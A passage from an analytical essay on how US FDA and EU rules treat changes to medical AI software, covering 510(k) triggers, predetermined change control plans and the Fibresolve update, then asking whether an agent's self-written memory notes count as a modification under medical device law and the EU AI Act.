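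The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency applies the first of these to software. Both good and bad effects count. A manufacturer that changes its software to improve clinical outcomes significantly, or in response to adverse events, will probably need a new 510(k) whatever it concludes in the rest of its analysis. If the manufacturer's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must submit a 510(k) even if every later test goes well. If it has decided not to submit, an unexpected test result should make it reconsider.

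For any other change, the manufacturer works through a flowchart:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it probably needs no submission.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? Again, it probably needs no submission.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control effectively? Does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If the answer to either is yes, the manufacturer should submit.
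4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied directly to the intended use? If so, the manufacturer should submit.

Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. Manufacturers often have to judge risk by severity alone, because software failures are systematic and the usual statistical methods cannot estimate their probability.

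If none of the answers leads to a submission, the manufacturer keeps a written record of its reasoning, which the FDA sees only if an investigator asks for it. If the manufacturer does have to submit, it needs a new 510(k) rather than an amendment to the old clearance, according to the FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*. A shorter "Special 510(k)" may be enough when the intended use and the fundamental technology stay the same.

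Two of the FDA's examples show how fine the distinctions can be. In both, a laboratory analyser mixes new records about its chemicals with old ones. In the first, the cause is a coding error, so the manufacturer corrects the code and files its reasoning. In the second, the programmer correctly followed a badly worded requirement. The manufacturer has to rewrite the specification, so it can no longer say that it is returning to the old one and must go on to question 3.

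Small changes can also add up, so the manufacturer should compare each new version with the most recently cleared version, rather than with the previous version, and submit a new 510(k) once the cumulative effect is significant. Compliance depends largely on the manufacturer's honesty and record-keeping. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (2022) describes a company that changed its device's design, components, manufacture and intended use over time without a new 510(k). The FDA discovered this during an inspection mainly about quality.

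### The European flowchart

The closest European counterpart has a much narrower legal purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced older directives in May 2021, but manufacturers may keep selling "legacy devices" approved under those directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. They lose this right if they significantly change the design or intended purpose. *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, 2023) explains what counts as significant for this rule. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states, published it. The guidance is not binding and does not cover devices certified under the new Regulation.

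For a change to software, the manufacturer answers five questions, and one yes makes the change significant:

- Is there a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
- Does an algorithm that acts on its own output (a closed loop) replace something the user had to enter?
- Is there a new user interface, medical feature, connection to other systems or way of presenting data?
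- Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

Under the chart alone, any algorithm change would be significant, but the examples in the text are more lenient. In the examples, a change is significant if it affects how the device works or is controlled and may alter the diagnosis or therapy. A change that affects control but not diagnosis or treatment is not significant. Bug fixes that restore the original specification, security updates and new interface languages are normally not significant either, but replacing a keyboard with a touchscreen is.

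The manufacturer must justify its decision on whether a change is significant and keep the evidence. A notified body that issued the original certificate checks changes during its regular surveillance or when the manufacturer submits them, and it can confirm in writing that the certificate remains valid. It cannot issue a new certificate under the old directives, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change must take the device through the newer, separate procedure. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to leave old products unchanged.

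The same safety fix can have opposite outcomes in the EU and the US. In the EU, a correction that the national authority has assessed and accepted generally counts as non-significant. In the US, the FDA lists a change intended to significantly reduce a known risk as an example of one that probably needs a new submission.

### Three changes to one device

Our example is an invented program that reads chest scans and scores each patient's likelihood of lung cancer. It combines the scan with whatever the patient's stored record contains, such as earlier scans and diagnoses. For the European column, we assume it is a legacy device.

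| Change | US test | EU test for legacy devices |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fix:** the program cut off the last digit of some patient numbers, contrary to its specification | Restores the cleared specification; keep the reasoning on file | Restores the original specification; not significant |
| **Retraining:** the manufacturer trains the model on 50,000 more scans | Could significantly affect clinical performance; new 510(k) | Changed algorithm that may alter diagnoses; significant |
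| **New history:** a hospital loads ten years of old records, and scores change although code and weights do not | No change to the software; the flowchart does not come into play | No change to the algorithm or database structure; the flowchart does not come into play |

The bug fix closely resembles an example in the FDA's guidance, where a manufacturer corrects truncated specimen numbers and only has to document the change. The retraining resembles another, where a manufacturer improves an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The manufacturer should submit that change for review because it alters how many arrhythmias the device catches and how many false alarms it raises. The European guidance does not mention machine learning, but it is concerned with changes that can alter a diagnosis, and after retraining the same scan can lead to a different one. This is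 true even if retraining is taken to change only the model's numbers and not its algorithm.

The third change falls outside both tests. The FDA defines software as a set of electronic instructions, and old patient records are not instructions. On the European chart, the hospital has added rows to a database without changing its structure. The answer could be different if the manufacturer had built a new connection to fetch the records, because that could count as a new channel to other systems.

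This is sensible for most devices. A program that calculates insulin doses constantly receives new glucose readings, and nobody would want a regulator to review each one. The same reasoning works for the lung program if the manufacturer tested it on patients with both long and short histories. If the manufacturer tested it mainly on patients with empty records, the import moves the program outside its assessed range. A doctor might notice odd scores, but neither flowchart has a step requiring the manufacturer to check.

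This gap exists because both tests begin with a change made by the manufacturer. The names the FDA lists that a manufacturer might give a software change, such as bug fix, hot fix, patch and tweak, all describe things a programmer does. The FDA's rule on cumulative effects would suit gradual change rather well, because it compares the present device with the cleared one, but the manufacturer makes that comparison only when it changes something. An agent that writes itself a note after every consultation could store thousands of notes without triggering the comparison.

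*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of agents that help analyse tissue samples, calls for documented change control beyond code changes, whenever someone updates an agent's instructions, tools or knowledge sources. This would cover the hospital's import if the records count as a knowledge source. Change control would be harder to apply to notes that the agent writes itself, because no one decides on each update.

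### Why early AI devices were locked

If every retraining that might affect performance needs a new 510(k), a device that retrains itself nightly would need a new one every day. A manufacturer can avoid this by locking the algorithm before applying for clearance. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) reported that the FDA had not yet authorised any fully adaptive algorithm, but had begun asking applicants for protocols for later changes.

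Locking may lead a manufacturer to leave a device unchanged even when new data could improve it. Applying for approval takes time and money, and the manufacturer also reveals to the regulator that the current version has shortcomings. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, examined updates to AI devices authorised by the FDA and found only six that reported retraining. That is very few for a technology whose main attraction is that it can learn, but the policy may not be the only reason, since good new training data are also expensive.

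The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI-based medical software, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, describes the traditional system of device regulation as "not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". The agency expected many changes to AI devices to involve retraining or a new model architecture, both of which would need review under its 2017 guidance. It proposed that manufacturers could agree limits on future changes with the FDA in advance, then monitor and report on the device in use. More than a hundred manufacturers, associations and others responded. According to JD Supra (2019), their support varied, and they largely wanted the FDA to clarify its expectations and align with the standards industry was already developing.

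Under the paper's definition, a locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. A device built on a language model would usually fail the first condition even if it stored nothing, because its output is partly random. The definition also does not specify what counts as input. If the lung program's patient history is part of the input x, the program is locked, because the same scan with the same history always gets the same score. If the history is part of the state s, the same scan can get one score before the import and another after it. A manufacturer could defend either description, and the choice determines whether its product counts as adaptive.

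For adaptive algorithms, the FDA separates learning from updating. The algorithm first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and its behaviour changes later, when a new version goes into use. Even if the whole process is automatic, someone can test the new version before it goes into use. Stored memory often doesn't allow such a test, because a note can take effect the next time the agent retrieves it. The FDA did foresee some current uses of memory. It mentions algorithms that adapt to a hospital's patients or a particular physician's preferences, which is close to how the recruitment agent adapts to its recruiters.

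### The case for monitoring

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, call the choice between a fixed algorithm and one that can learn the "update problem". They think the FDA put too much weight on it and that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the main risks of medical AI, several of which affect both kinds.

One risk is *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of cases, such as when a hospital that used to scan mostly smokers begins to screen everyone over 50. Another is *concept drift*, a change in how the data relate to the right answer. For example, a test result that used to predict a poor outcome could become much less worrying after a new treatment is introduced. In the notation of the first section, covariate shift replaces the population P₀ with P₁, while concept drift changes which outputs count as errors.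 Locking the weights θ prevents neither and stops the algorithm from adjusting. The third risk is instability, in which the model treats similar patients differently.

Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and to rely less on plans for future changes. Their argument concerns predictive algorithms, but it applies well to stored state, because someone who monitors results does not need to know in advance what will change or who will change it. If the lung program began to raise many more false alarms, good monitoring could reveal this whether the cause was a retrained model, an imported archive or a new group of patients.

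Monitoring after release would not reveal a bad version quickly, because a doctor may need months to find out whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Until then, monitoring can show that the rate of alarms has changed, but not whether the alarms are right. Patients bear the risk in the meantime. A review before release can stop a bad version from reaching them.

### Regulating the whole system of use

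The same four scholars went further the next year in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020), arguing that regulators should assess the whole arrangement in which people use a medical AI. That arrangement includes the staff who enter the data, the physicians who react to the output and the insurers who decide what to pay for. Their definition of "system" is much wider than the EU AI Act's.

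Their best example starts from a case in the FDA's discussion paper, in which a program warns intensive care staff that a patient is about to become unstable. After retraining, it has the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms, but it gives its warning 15 minutes earlier. Nurses may come to doubt an alarm that sounds long before anything visible happens and start ignoring it, so the change may not be the improvement it appears to be. No test of the program alone would show this. Gerke and colleagues also cite a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which found that physicians did no better with it and in some ways did worse.

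In another of their examples, a regulator approves a program because a physician can always overrule it. If an insurer then pays only for what the program recommends, physicians will rarely overrule it, even though the code, the weights and the instructions for use have not changed. Because the surroundings of a locked algorithm can change, Gerke and colleagues conclude that approval under a full system approach would have to be tentative and open to re-evaluation. It might even be limited to one hospital and its trained users. They compare this with Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics for certain treatments and approves their use patient by patient.

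They also concede that regulators cannot do this at present. The FDA lacks the staff and expertise, would face political resistance, and by long tradition does not regulate the practice of medicine. They suggest starting with studies of how clinicians react to a device, compulsory training for users, inspections of how hospitals use it, and statistics that could show when its users' decisions start to drift. Several of these steps would suit a device with memory. For example, an inspector checking how a hospital uses the lung program could find the imported archive, which would not appear in the manufacturer's change file.

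### Replies

*Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, objects that regulating a product throughout its life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market for healthcare AI. Monitoring does favour large companies, which can spread the expense over many hospitals and often have easier access to data on results. But this is more an argument about who should pay for monitoring than evidence that a single review before release is enough.

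A harder statistical objection to answer is that devices allowed to keep learning can get worse even if each update passes a test. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* agrees that locking a device wastes its ability to learn, but treats the approval of successive updates as a long series of hypothesis tests. It warns of "bio-creep", a problem familiar from trials in which a new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than the old one. If each update may be up to δ worse than its predecessor, then after k updates the device may be kδ worse than the original. Ten updates with a margin of one percentage point could lower accuracy by ten points. Bad updates can also pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, the probability that at least one of 20 independent bad updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

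The FDA limits this creep by requiring that each version be compared with the cleared device rather than the previous version, but every new clearance resets the baseline. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project the agency began with the University of California, San Francisco, in December 2020 to develop statistical methods that let algorithms keep changing safely.

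Others doubt that the existing framework can be repaired. Kim (2026), a legal scholar at Ohio State University, calls it a critical error to treat medical AI as a medical device, because substantial equivalence is incompatible with how machine learning works. The comparison in a 510(k) does suit products whose relevant features do not change. But a separate regime for AI would still have to specify which changes need a new review, and the lung program would raise the same question under it.

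The Paragon Institute (2025), a think tank, takes the middle position that review before release is necessary but insufficient, because small changes in data can take time to cause visible problems. It proposes adding targeted surveillance after release. This view is more convincing for a device with stored state, because a review can test the program with short, long and faulty histories before any patient depends on it, and surveillance can catch problems caused by histories that nobody thought to test. The FDA has since adopted the approach that Babic and colleagues wanted it to rely on less, and now lets manufacturers get specified changes approved in advance.

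## Can a regulator approve changes before they are made?

In the United States, the FDA can approve changes to a medical device before they are made. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, or PCCP, together with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises both the plan and the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without another submission. The FDA decides in advance what test results are good enough, and the manufacturer runs the tests.

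Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, such as retraining the lung program in the previous section. They do not cover ordinary bug fixes.

### The legal basis

The FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance in its 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices cleared through a 510(k) and higher-risk devices, which need a fuller review called premarket approval. The FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its *predicate*, the older device with which the FDA compared it. The first condition prevents a manufacturer from selling an unfinished device on the promise that updates will make it safe.

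Section 515C also restricts which versions can serve as predicates. If a manufacturer has updated its program three times under a plan, a competitor must compare its own product with the version from before those updates. The FDA never reviewed the updated versions individually, so none of them can serve as a predicate unless the manufacturer later takes it through a separate 510(k).

The law applies to every type of device. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff said the law was already in force and needed no further rules. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, gives detailed advice for AI. It divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and recommended the same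 content for a plan.

### The description of modifications

In this part, the manufacturer lists each planned change, gives the reason for it and links it to a test. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. Three types of change are generally suitable. The manufacturer may retrain the model on more data of the same kind to improve its performance. It may make the device work with new sources of data, such as another make of scanner, or add a limited new input, such as the patient's age. It may also adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA has already authorised it.

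The manufacturer must also specify whether each change is manual or automatic. In a *manual* change, a person takes part, such as by reviewing the new version or deciding when to release it. In an *automatic* change, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, the software updates itself. The agency will consider plans with automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them. A device may change once a year or continuously as it adapts to new data.

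*Global* changes apply to every copy of the device on the market. *Local* changes differ between hospitals or even between patients, and the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify them. After a few local updates, ten hospitals could be using ten different versions of the same product. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, notes that some jurisdictions may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient. It also asks manufacturers to consider how local and global changes interact. For example, a hospital's adjustment might correct a weakness that the next global version no longer has.

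No plan may take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also thinks that most changes to the *indications for use*, the conditions and patients for which a device is meant, are too hard to assess in advance, though it may accept a few, such as use with an additional component. The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices that already have authorised plans:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
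|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within an agreed margin | Claiming that the monitor can predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | Use with a thermographic camera, or a version for patients |
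| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity after retraining; use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at the sites concerned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The monitor's manufacturer retrained the model to improve its sensitivity and noticed only afterwards that the new version could also predict problems. The plan contained no methods for testing predictions, so the manufacturer cannot use it to add a claim that the monitor predicts problems.

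### The modification protocol

Here the manufacturer describes how it will develop, test and release each change. The FDA expects four components.

*Data management* covers how the manufacturer will collect new cases and establish the right answer for each, for example by having several specialists agree on a diagnosis. The developers must not have access to the test cases. If the manufacturer plans to reuse the test cases, the FDA asks it to explain how it will stop the developers from gradually learning what is in them.

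*Retraining* covers the parts of the software that may change and the events that start the process, such as a set date, a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the data.

*Performance evaluation* covers the measures, the statistical tests and the results a new version must achieve. The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. IMDRF adds that the pass mark should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

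*Update procedures* cover how a new version reaches users, how the manufacturer revises the label, and how it monitors the device afterwards. Among other things, the FDA asks whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data on the new model and tell people if their results differ in a way that matters clinically.

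If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as damaged test files. In *Small Change*, a commentary on the guidance, Baumhardt (2025) concludes that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks a change. Retesting needs strict limits because each attempt, like each update in a long series, gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

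The ventilator example in the table shows how closely a manufacturer must follow its protocol. The change is in the plan, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard, so the change needs a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan and releases the change anyway, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

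### The impact assessment

In the last part, the manufacturer compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one change. It discusses the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. It also has to consider the combined effect of all the changes and how one change affects another.

The combined effect of planned changes is much easier to assess when a manufacturer lists only a few. Three independent changes allow eight possible versions of a device, including the original, while ten allow 1,024. The FDA does not ask manufacturers to test every combination. IMDRF wants them to describe the cumulative effect "where possible" and expects them to keep monitoring the accumulated changes after release.

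### One update with numbers

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. In 2024 the FDA authorised it and a plan for later changes through *De Novo*, a route for new types of device that have no predicate. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company tested version 2 under that plan.

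Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a deep breath). If the forced vital capacity is missing, the device uses version 1.

Like the original, version 2 had to show that it identified more than 30% of patients with the disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly left out more than 80% of patients without it (its *specificity*). It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant ruling out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure, a margin the company had fixed in the plan. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

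| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed the comparison easily because the lower ends of the intervals, −1.2 and −0.5, are far above −10. The study does not show that version 2 is better, since both intervals include zero. The two versions gave different answers for only ten of the 300 patients.

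The fixed minimum was stricter than the ten-point margin, which sounds generous when the original sensitivity is only 41%. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%, a version must identify at least 33 of the 83 patients. Version 1 identified 34, so a new version that identified two fewer would have failed.

The evidence has weaknesses. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, and the company had already used the same 300 patients to test version 1, although none of them were in the training data. Both versions found only 11.8% of the IPF patients whose breathing capacity was still good, so the new inputs did not help with the milder cases that doctors find hardest to recognise. But the plan worked as lawmakers intended, because the manufacturer made one specific change, tested it against limits set in advance and did not need a new submission.

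### How common plans are and what the public can see

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. They came from manufacturers in nine countries. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December of that year, so most of these manufacturers must have written their plans without it.

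The share among all AI devices is probably much lower, because many of them reached the market before Congress created the legal basis for plans. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025.

The effort involved may also discourage manufacturers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a plan takes substantial work before authorisation and that it is not yet clear whether updates will arrive sooner. It also worries that the FDA may treat companies inconsistently because it advises each one individually on matters such as automatic updates. A manufacturer whose device is already on sale needs a new submission to add a plan. IMDRF suggests that companies can avoid delaying a launch by including the plan with their first change submission instead of the original application. If the FDA and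 the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device without it.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary include the planned changes, the test methods, the required results and how users will learn about updates. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Summaries of AI devices often omit basic facts about testing. Of the 168 from 2024, only 77 gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and 26 covered race or ethnicity. A reader who does not know which patients were in the original test cannot judge what it means for a later version to perform equally well. For Fibresolve, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues publish the margin and the minimum scores, but the full architecture and training procedure remain proprietary.

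### Generative AI and agents

The FDA's guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific advice on it. When someone raised this in the January 2025 webinar, an FDA scientist recommended discussing plans for generative AI with the agency before submitting them. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

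On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), and invited comments until 19 October. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. The discussion paper contains 26 questions and a possible way to rate risk. The rating would depend on how independently the software acts, from providing information to acting without supervision, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

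According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the questions also cover agents and "device master files" for foundation models. A master file lets one company give the FDA confidential information that other companies can then rely on in their own submissions. This could help a device manufacturer that builds on a language model it did not train. But the manufacturer still could not predict when the model's maker will release a new version or how that version will behave, so such a change would be hard to describe in a plan.

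*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the discussion paper also suggests manufacturers could repeat a device's benchmark tests after modifying it. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. For now, a manufacturer that wants a plan for an agent has to work from guidance designed mainly for models that classify images and signals.

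### Other countries

Japan introduced a similar system before the United States. Since September 2020, its authorities have been able to confirm a manufacturer's plan for later improvements. The manufacturer then notifies them of the changes instead of applying for a new approval. Canada's system is closer to the American one. Health Canada's guidance of February 2025 allows manufacturers to include a plan for changes in a licence application for a device that uses machine learning.

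The United Kingdom has not gone as far. In October 2023, its regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for plans, and the British government has said it intends to include plans in its device regulations. British and American officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

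The European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation in December 2025. Under the proposal, a manufacturer could agree on a plan with its notified body and then make the planned changes without asking for approval each time. Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal before manufacturers can use it. The EU AI Act has a separate rule on changes that a provider determines in advance.

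IMDRF's 2026 document uses the same five principles as the joint work of 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the product. The document is not binding, and it warns that countries differ in which changes need a submission and therefore which belong in a plan. A manufacturer that sells the same device in several countries may be free to release an update in one but have to wait for approval in another.

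### Does a stored note count as a change?

Suppose the manufacturer turns the lung program into an agent that learns from corrections. Whenever a radiologist changes one of its scores, the agent writes a note ("at this hospital, faint shadows at the base of the left lung usually come from the older scanner") and consults that note when scoring similar scans. Each hospital has its own notes. In the FDA's terms, this looks like an automatic, local and continuous change.

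It is unclear whether the rules on plans apply to the notes an agent writes. A plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. A single note would hardly need a new submission, although several thousand together might. The guidance also describes automatic changes as changes to the AI model, and a note does not change the model. The manufacturer could therefore argue that the FDA authorised note-writing as a function of the device at the start, so the device does not change when the agent writes a note.

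If the FDA accepted that argument, the manufacturer could skip the tests that a plan requires, even though the notes could affect diagnoses as much as retraining does. The original review would then have to cover everything the memory might later contain. If the FDA rejected the argument, the manufacturer would need a plan for notes that have not been written yet.

### The case for approving the update rule

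When the FDA authorised the retraining plan for Fibresolve, nobody knew the weights of version 2. The agency approved a procedure for producing and testing them. In the notation of the first section, it accepted a move from θ₀ to an unknown θ₁ on condition that θ₁ passed certain tests. It could similarly authorise the update rule U, which determines how the agent's memory changes, together with a test for the memory states that U produces.

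The FDA's draft guidance for all types of device, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), mentions a precedent from laboratory testing. Makers of tests that show which antibiotics work against an infection can revise the performance stated on their labels when the FDA posts new criteria for interpreting the results. They plan their response without knowing what the new criteria will be.

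For the lung agent, the manufacturer could restrict notes to scanners and image quality, allow at most 200 per hospital and delete each one after a year. New notes would not take effect immediately. Once a week, the software would combine them with the existing ones into a candidate memory s′ and test the agent with it. It would adopt s′ only if the test showed with 95% confidence that

Δ(s′) < δ,

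where Δ(s′) is again the rise in average harm or error, here measured from s₀, the memory at authorisation, and δ is the largest acceptable rise. If the candidate failed, the hospital would keep the previous week's memory. Comparing each candidate with s₀, and not with last week's memory, prevents the bio-creep described in the previous section.

Statisticians are also working on guarantees for systems that keep changing. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for an AI that evaluates a series of studies while its way of making decisions changes. For each study, the AI can reject the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect), retain it, or pass the study to a human expert. The guarantees limit how often the AI rejects a true null hypothesis. A medical agent can make many other kinds of mistake, so the theory as it stands does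 not cover the lung agent. But the agent could also pass cases to an expert, for instance by sending a scan to a radiologist whenever its score with the notes differs greatly from its score without them.

### The case against

The FDA wants changes to be specific and verifiable by the manufacturer, and "the agent will write useful notes" is neither. A retrained image model still takes the same kind of scan and produces the same kind of score, whereas a note in ordinary language can contain almost any instruction. If a radiologist keeps adding remarks about enlarged hearts, the agent may start reporting enlarged hearts itself, which would be a new function, like detecting collapsed lungs in the FDA's example. A filter that admits only notes about scanners would help, but the manufacturer would then have to show that the filter works. The guidance's worked examples of permitted changes all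 involve retraining a model or connecting it to other equipment, not stored experience.

The weekly test is also hard to carry out because it needs many confirmed cancer cases. Suppose the old and new memory lead to different answers in 10% of cancer cases. Even if gains and losses balance exactly, the manufacturer needs about 108 cases to rule out a five-point loss of sensitivity with 95% confidence, because 1.645 × √(0.10/108) ≈ 0.05. A small hospital might need years to collect that many.

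The manufacturer could test every hospital's agent on one central set of cases, which would cost little to rerun but would mostly measure how the agent behaves without using its notes, because a note about one hospital's old scanner will rarely affect scans from elsewhere. Using the same cases every week would also create the repeated-testing problem that the FDA raises in its questions about data.

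With many hospitals, some bad memories would pass by chance. If the manufacturer tests a new memory for each of 200 hospitals every week, it runs 10,400 tests a year. Suppose 1% of the candidates are worse than the margin allows and the test wrongly passes 5% of those. About five unacceptable memories would then go into use each year (10,400 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.2). A stricter test would let fewer through, but it would need more cases and reject more good memories. Separate memories for individual radiologists or patients would multiply the tests and leave even fewer cases for each.

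Someone also has to judge the results. The manufacturer can check a cancer score against a confirmed diagnosis. But if the agent writes reports, people cannot read thousands of them for every weekly test, so the manufacturer would probably use another AI model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge has selected. A manufacturer could do this for a new model version once or twice a year, but hardly for 200 memories every week.

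These objections are much weaker when the memory is simple. If each hospital's memory were a single number, such as the score at which the program raises an alarm, the manufacturer could keep it between 0.4 and 0.6 and test that whole range before applying for approval. It could do nearly the same with a short list of fixed options. The existing guidance seems to allow for such a plan, and the ventilator example, in which the manufacturer adapts the software to particular sites, is fairly similar.

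Free-text notes that take effect at once do not fit advance approval, because nobody can test them first. Releasing them in weekly batches would allow testing, but a radiologist who corrects the agent on Monday could see it repeat the mistake until the next release, or for longer if the new memory fails its test.

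## Does growing memory count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. For recruitment software, nobody else has to approve the plan. The provider describes the changes in its own technical documentation and covers them in its own conformity assessment. It must repeat that assessment if the recruitment agent's 4,000 notes amount to a *substantial modification*, which depends largely on what it means to have "foreseen" a change.

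### The legal test

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after its release, that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

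A change that meets both conditions requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, treats the changed system as a new one. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, examines these rules in detail in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank.

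Article 43(4) also contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the changes.

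Article 15 also requires providers of learning systems to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such *feedback loops*. The recruitment agent could easily develop one. If it ranks applicants with career gaps near the bottom, recruiters seldom read those applications or correct their ranking, so the memory fills with notes about other applicants.

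The European Parliament and Council left all these provisions unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### The older test for products

The concept comes from EU product law, which the European Commission explains in a non-binding notice of 2022 known as the *Blue Guide*. As the CERRE paper sets out, a modified product counts as new under the Guide if it meets three criteria:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
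- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased; and
- someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

If a workshop fits a much faster blade to a bench saw and sells it, the saw probably counts as a new product, but repainting the saw does not make it one. The Guide similarly treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

The AI Act kept the Blue Guide's criterion about foresight but changed the one about risk. A change counts under the Blue Guide only if it brings a different hazard or a higher risk, whereas under the Act it only has to affect compliance, and Recital 128 refers even more broadly to changes that *may* affect it. If a newer model made the recruitment agent more accurate for every group of applicants and created no new hazard, the agent would hardly count as a new product under the Blue Guide. A strict reader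 of the Act could still demand a new assessment, because the old test results would no longer describe the system.

Under the Guide, manufacturers need not repeat tests or documentation for aspects that a modification did not affect. A provider that adds a calendar tool, for example, would have little reason to redo its records on training data. The rule saves less work when the change is to the system's notes, because they could influence any ranking.

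### Can an agent's own notes be a change to the system?

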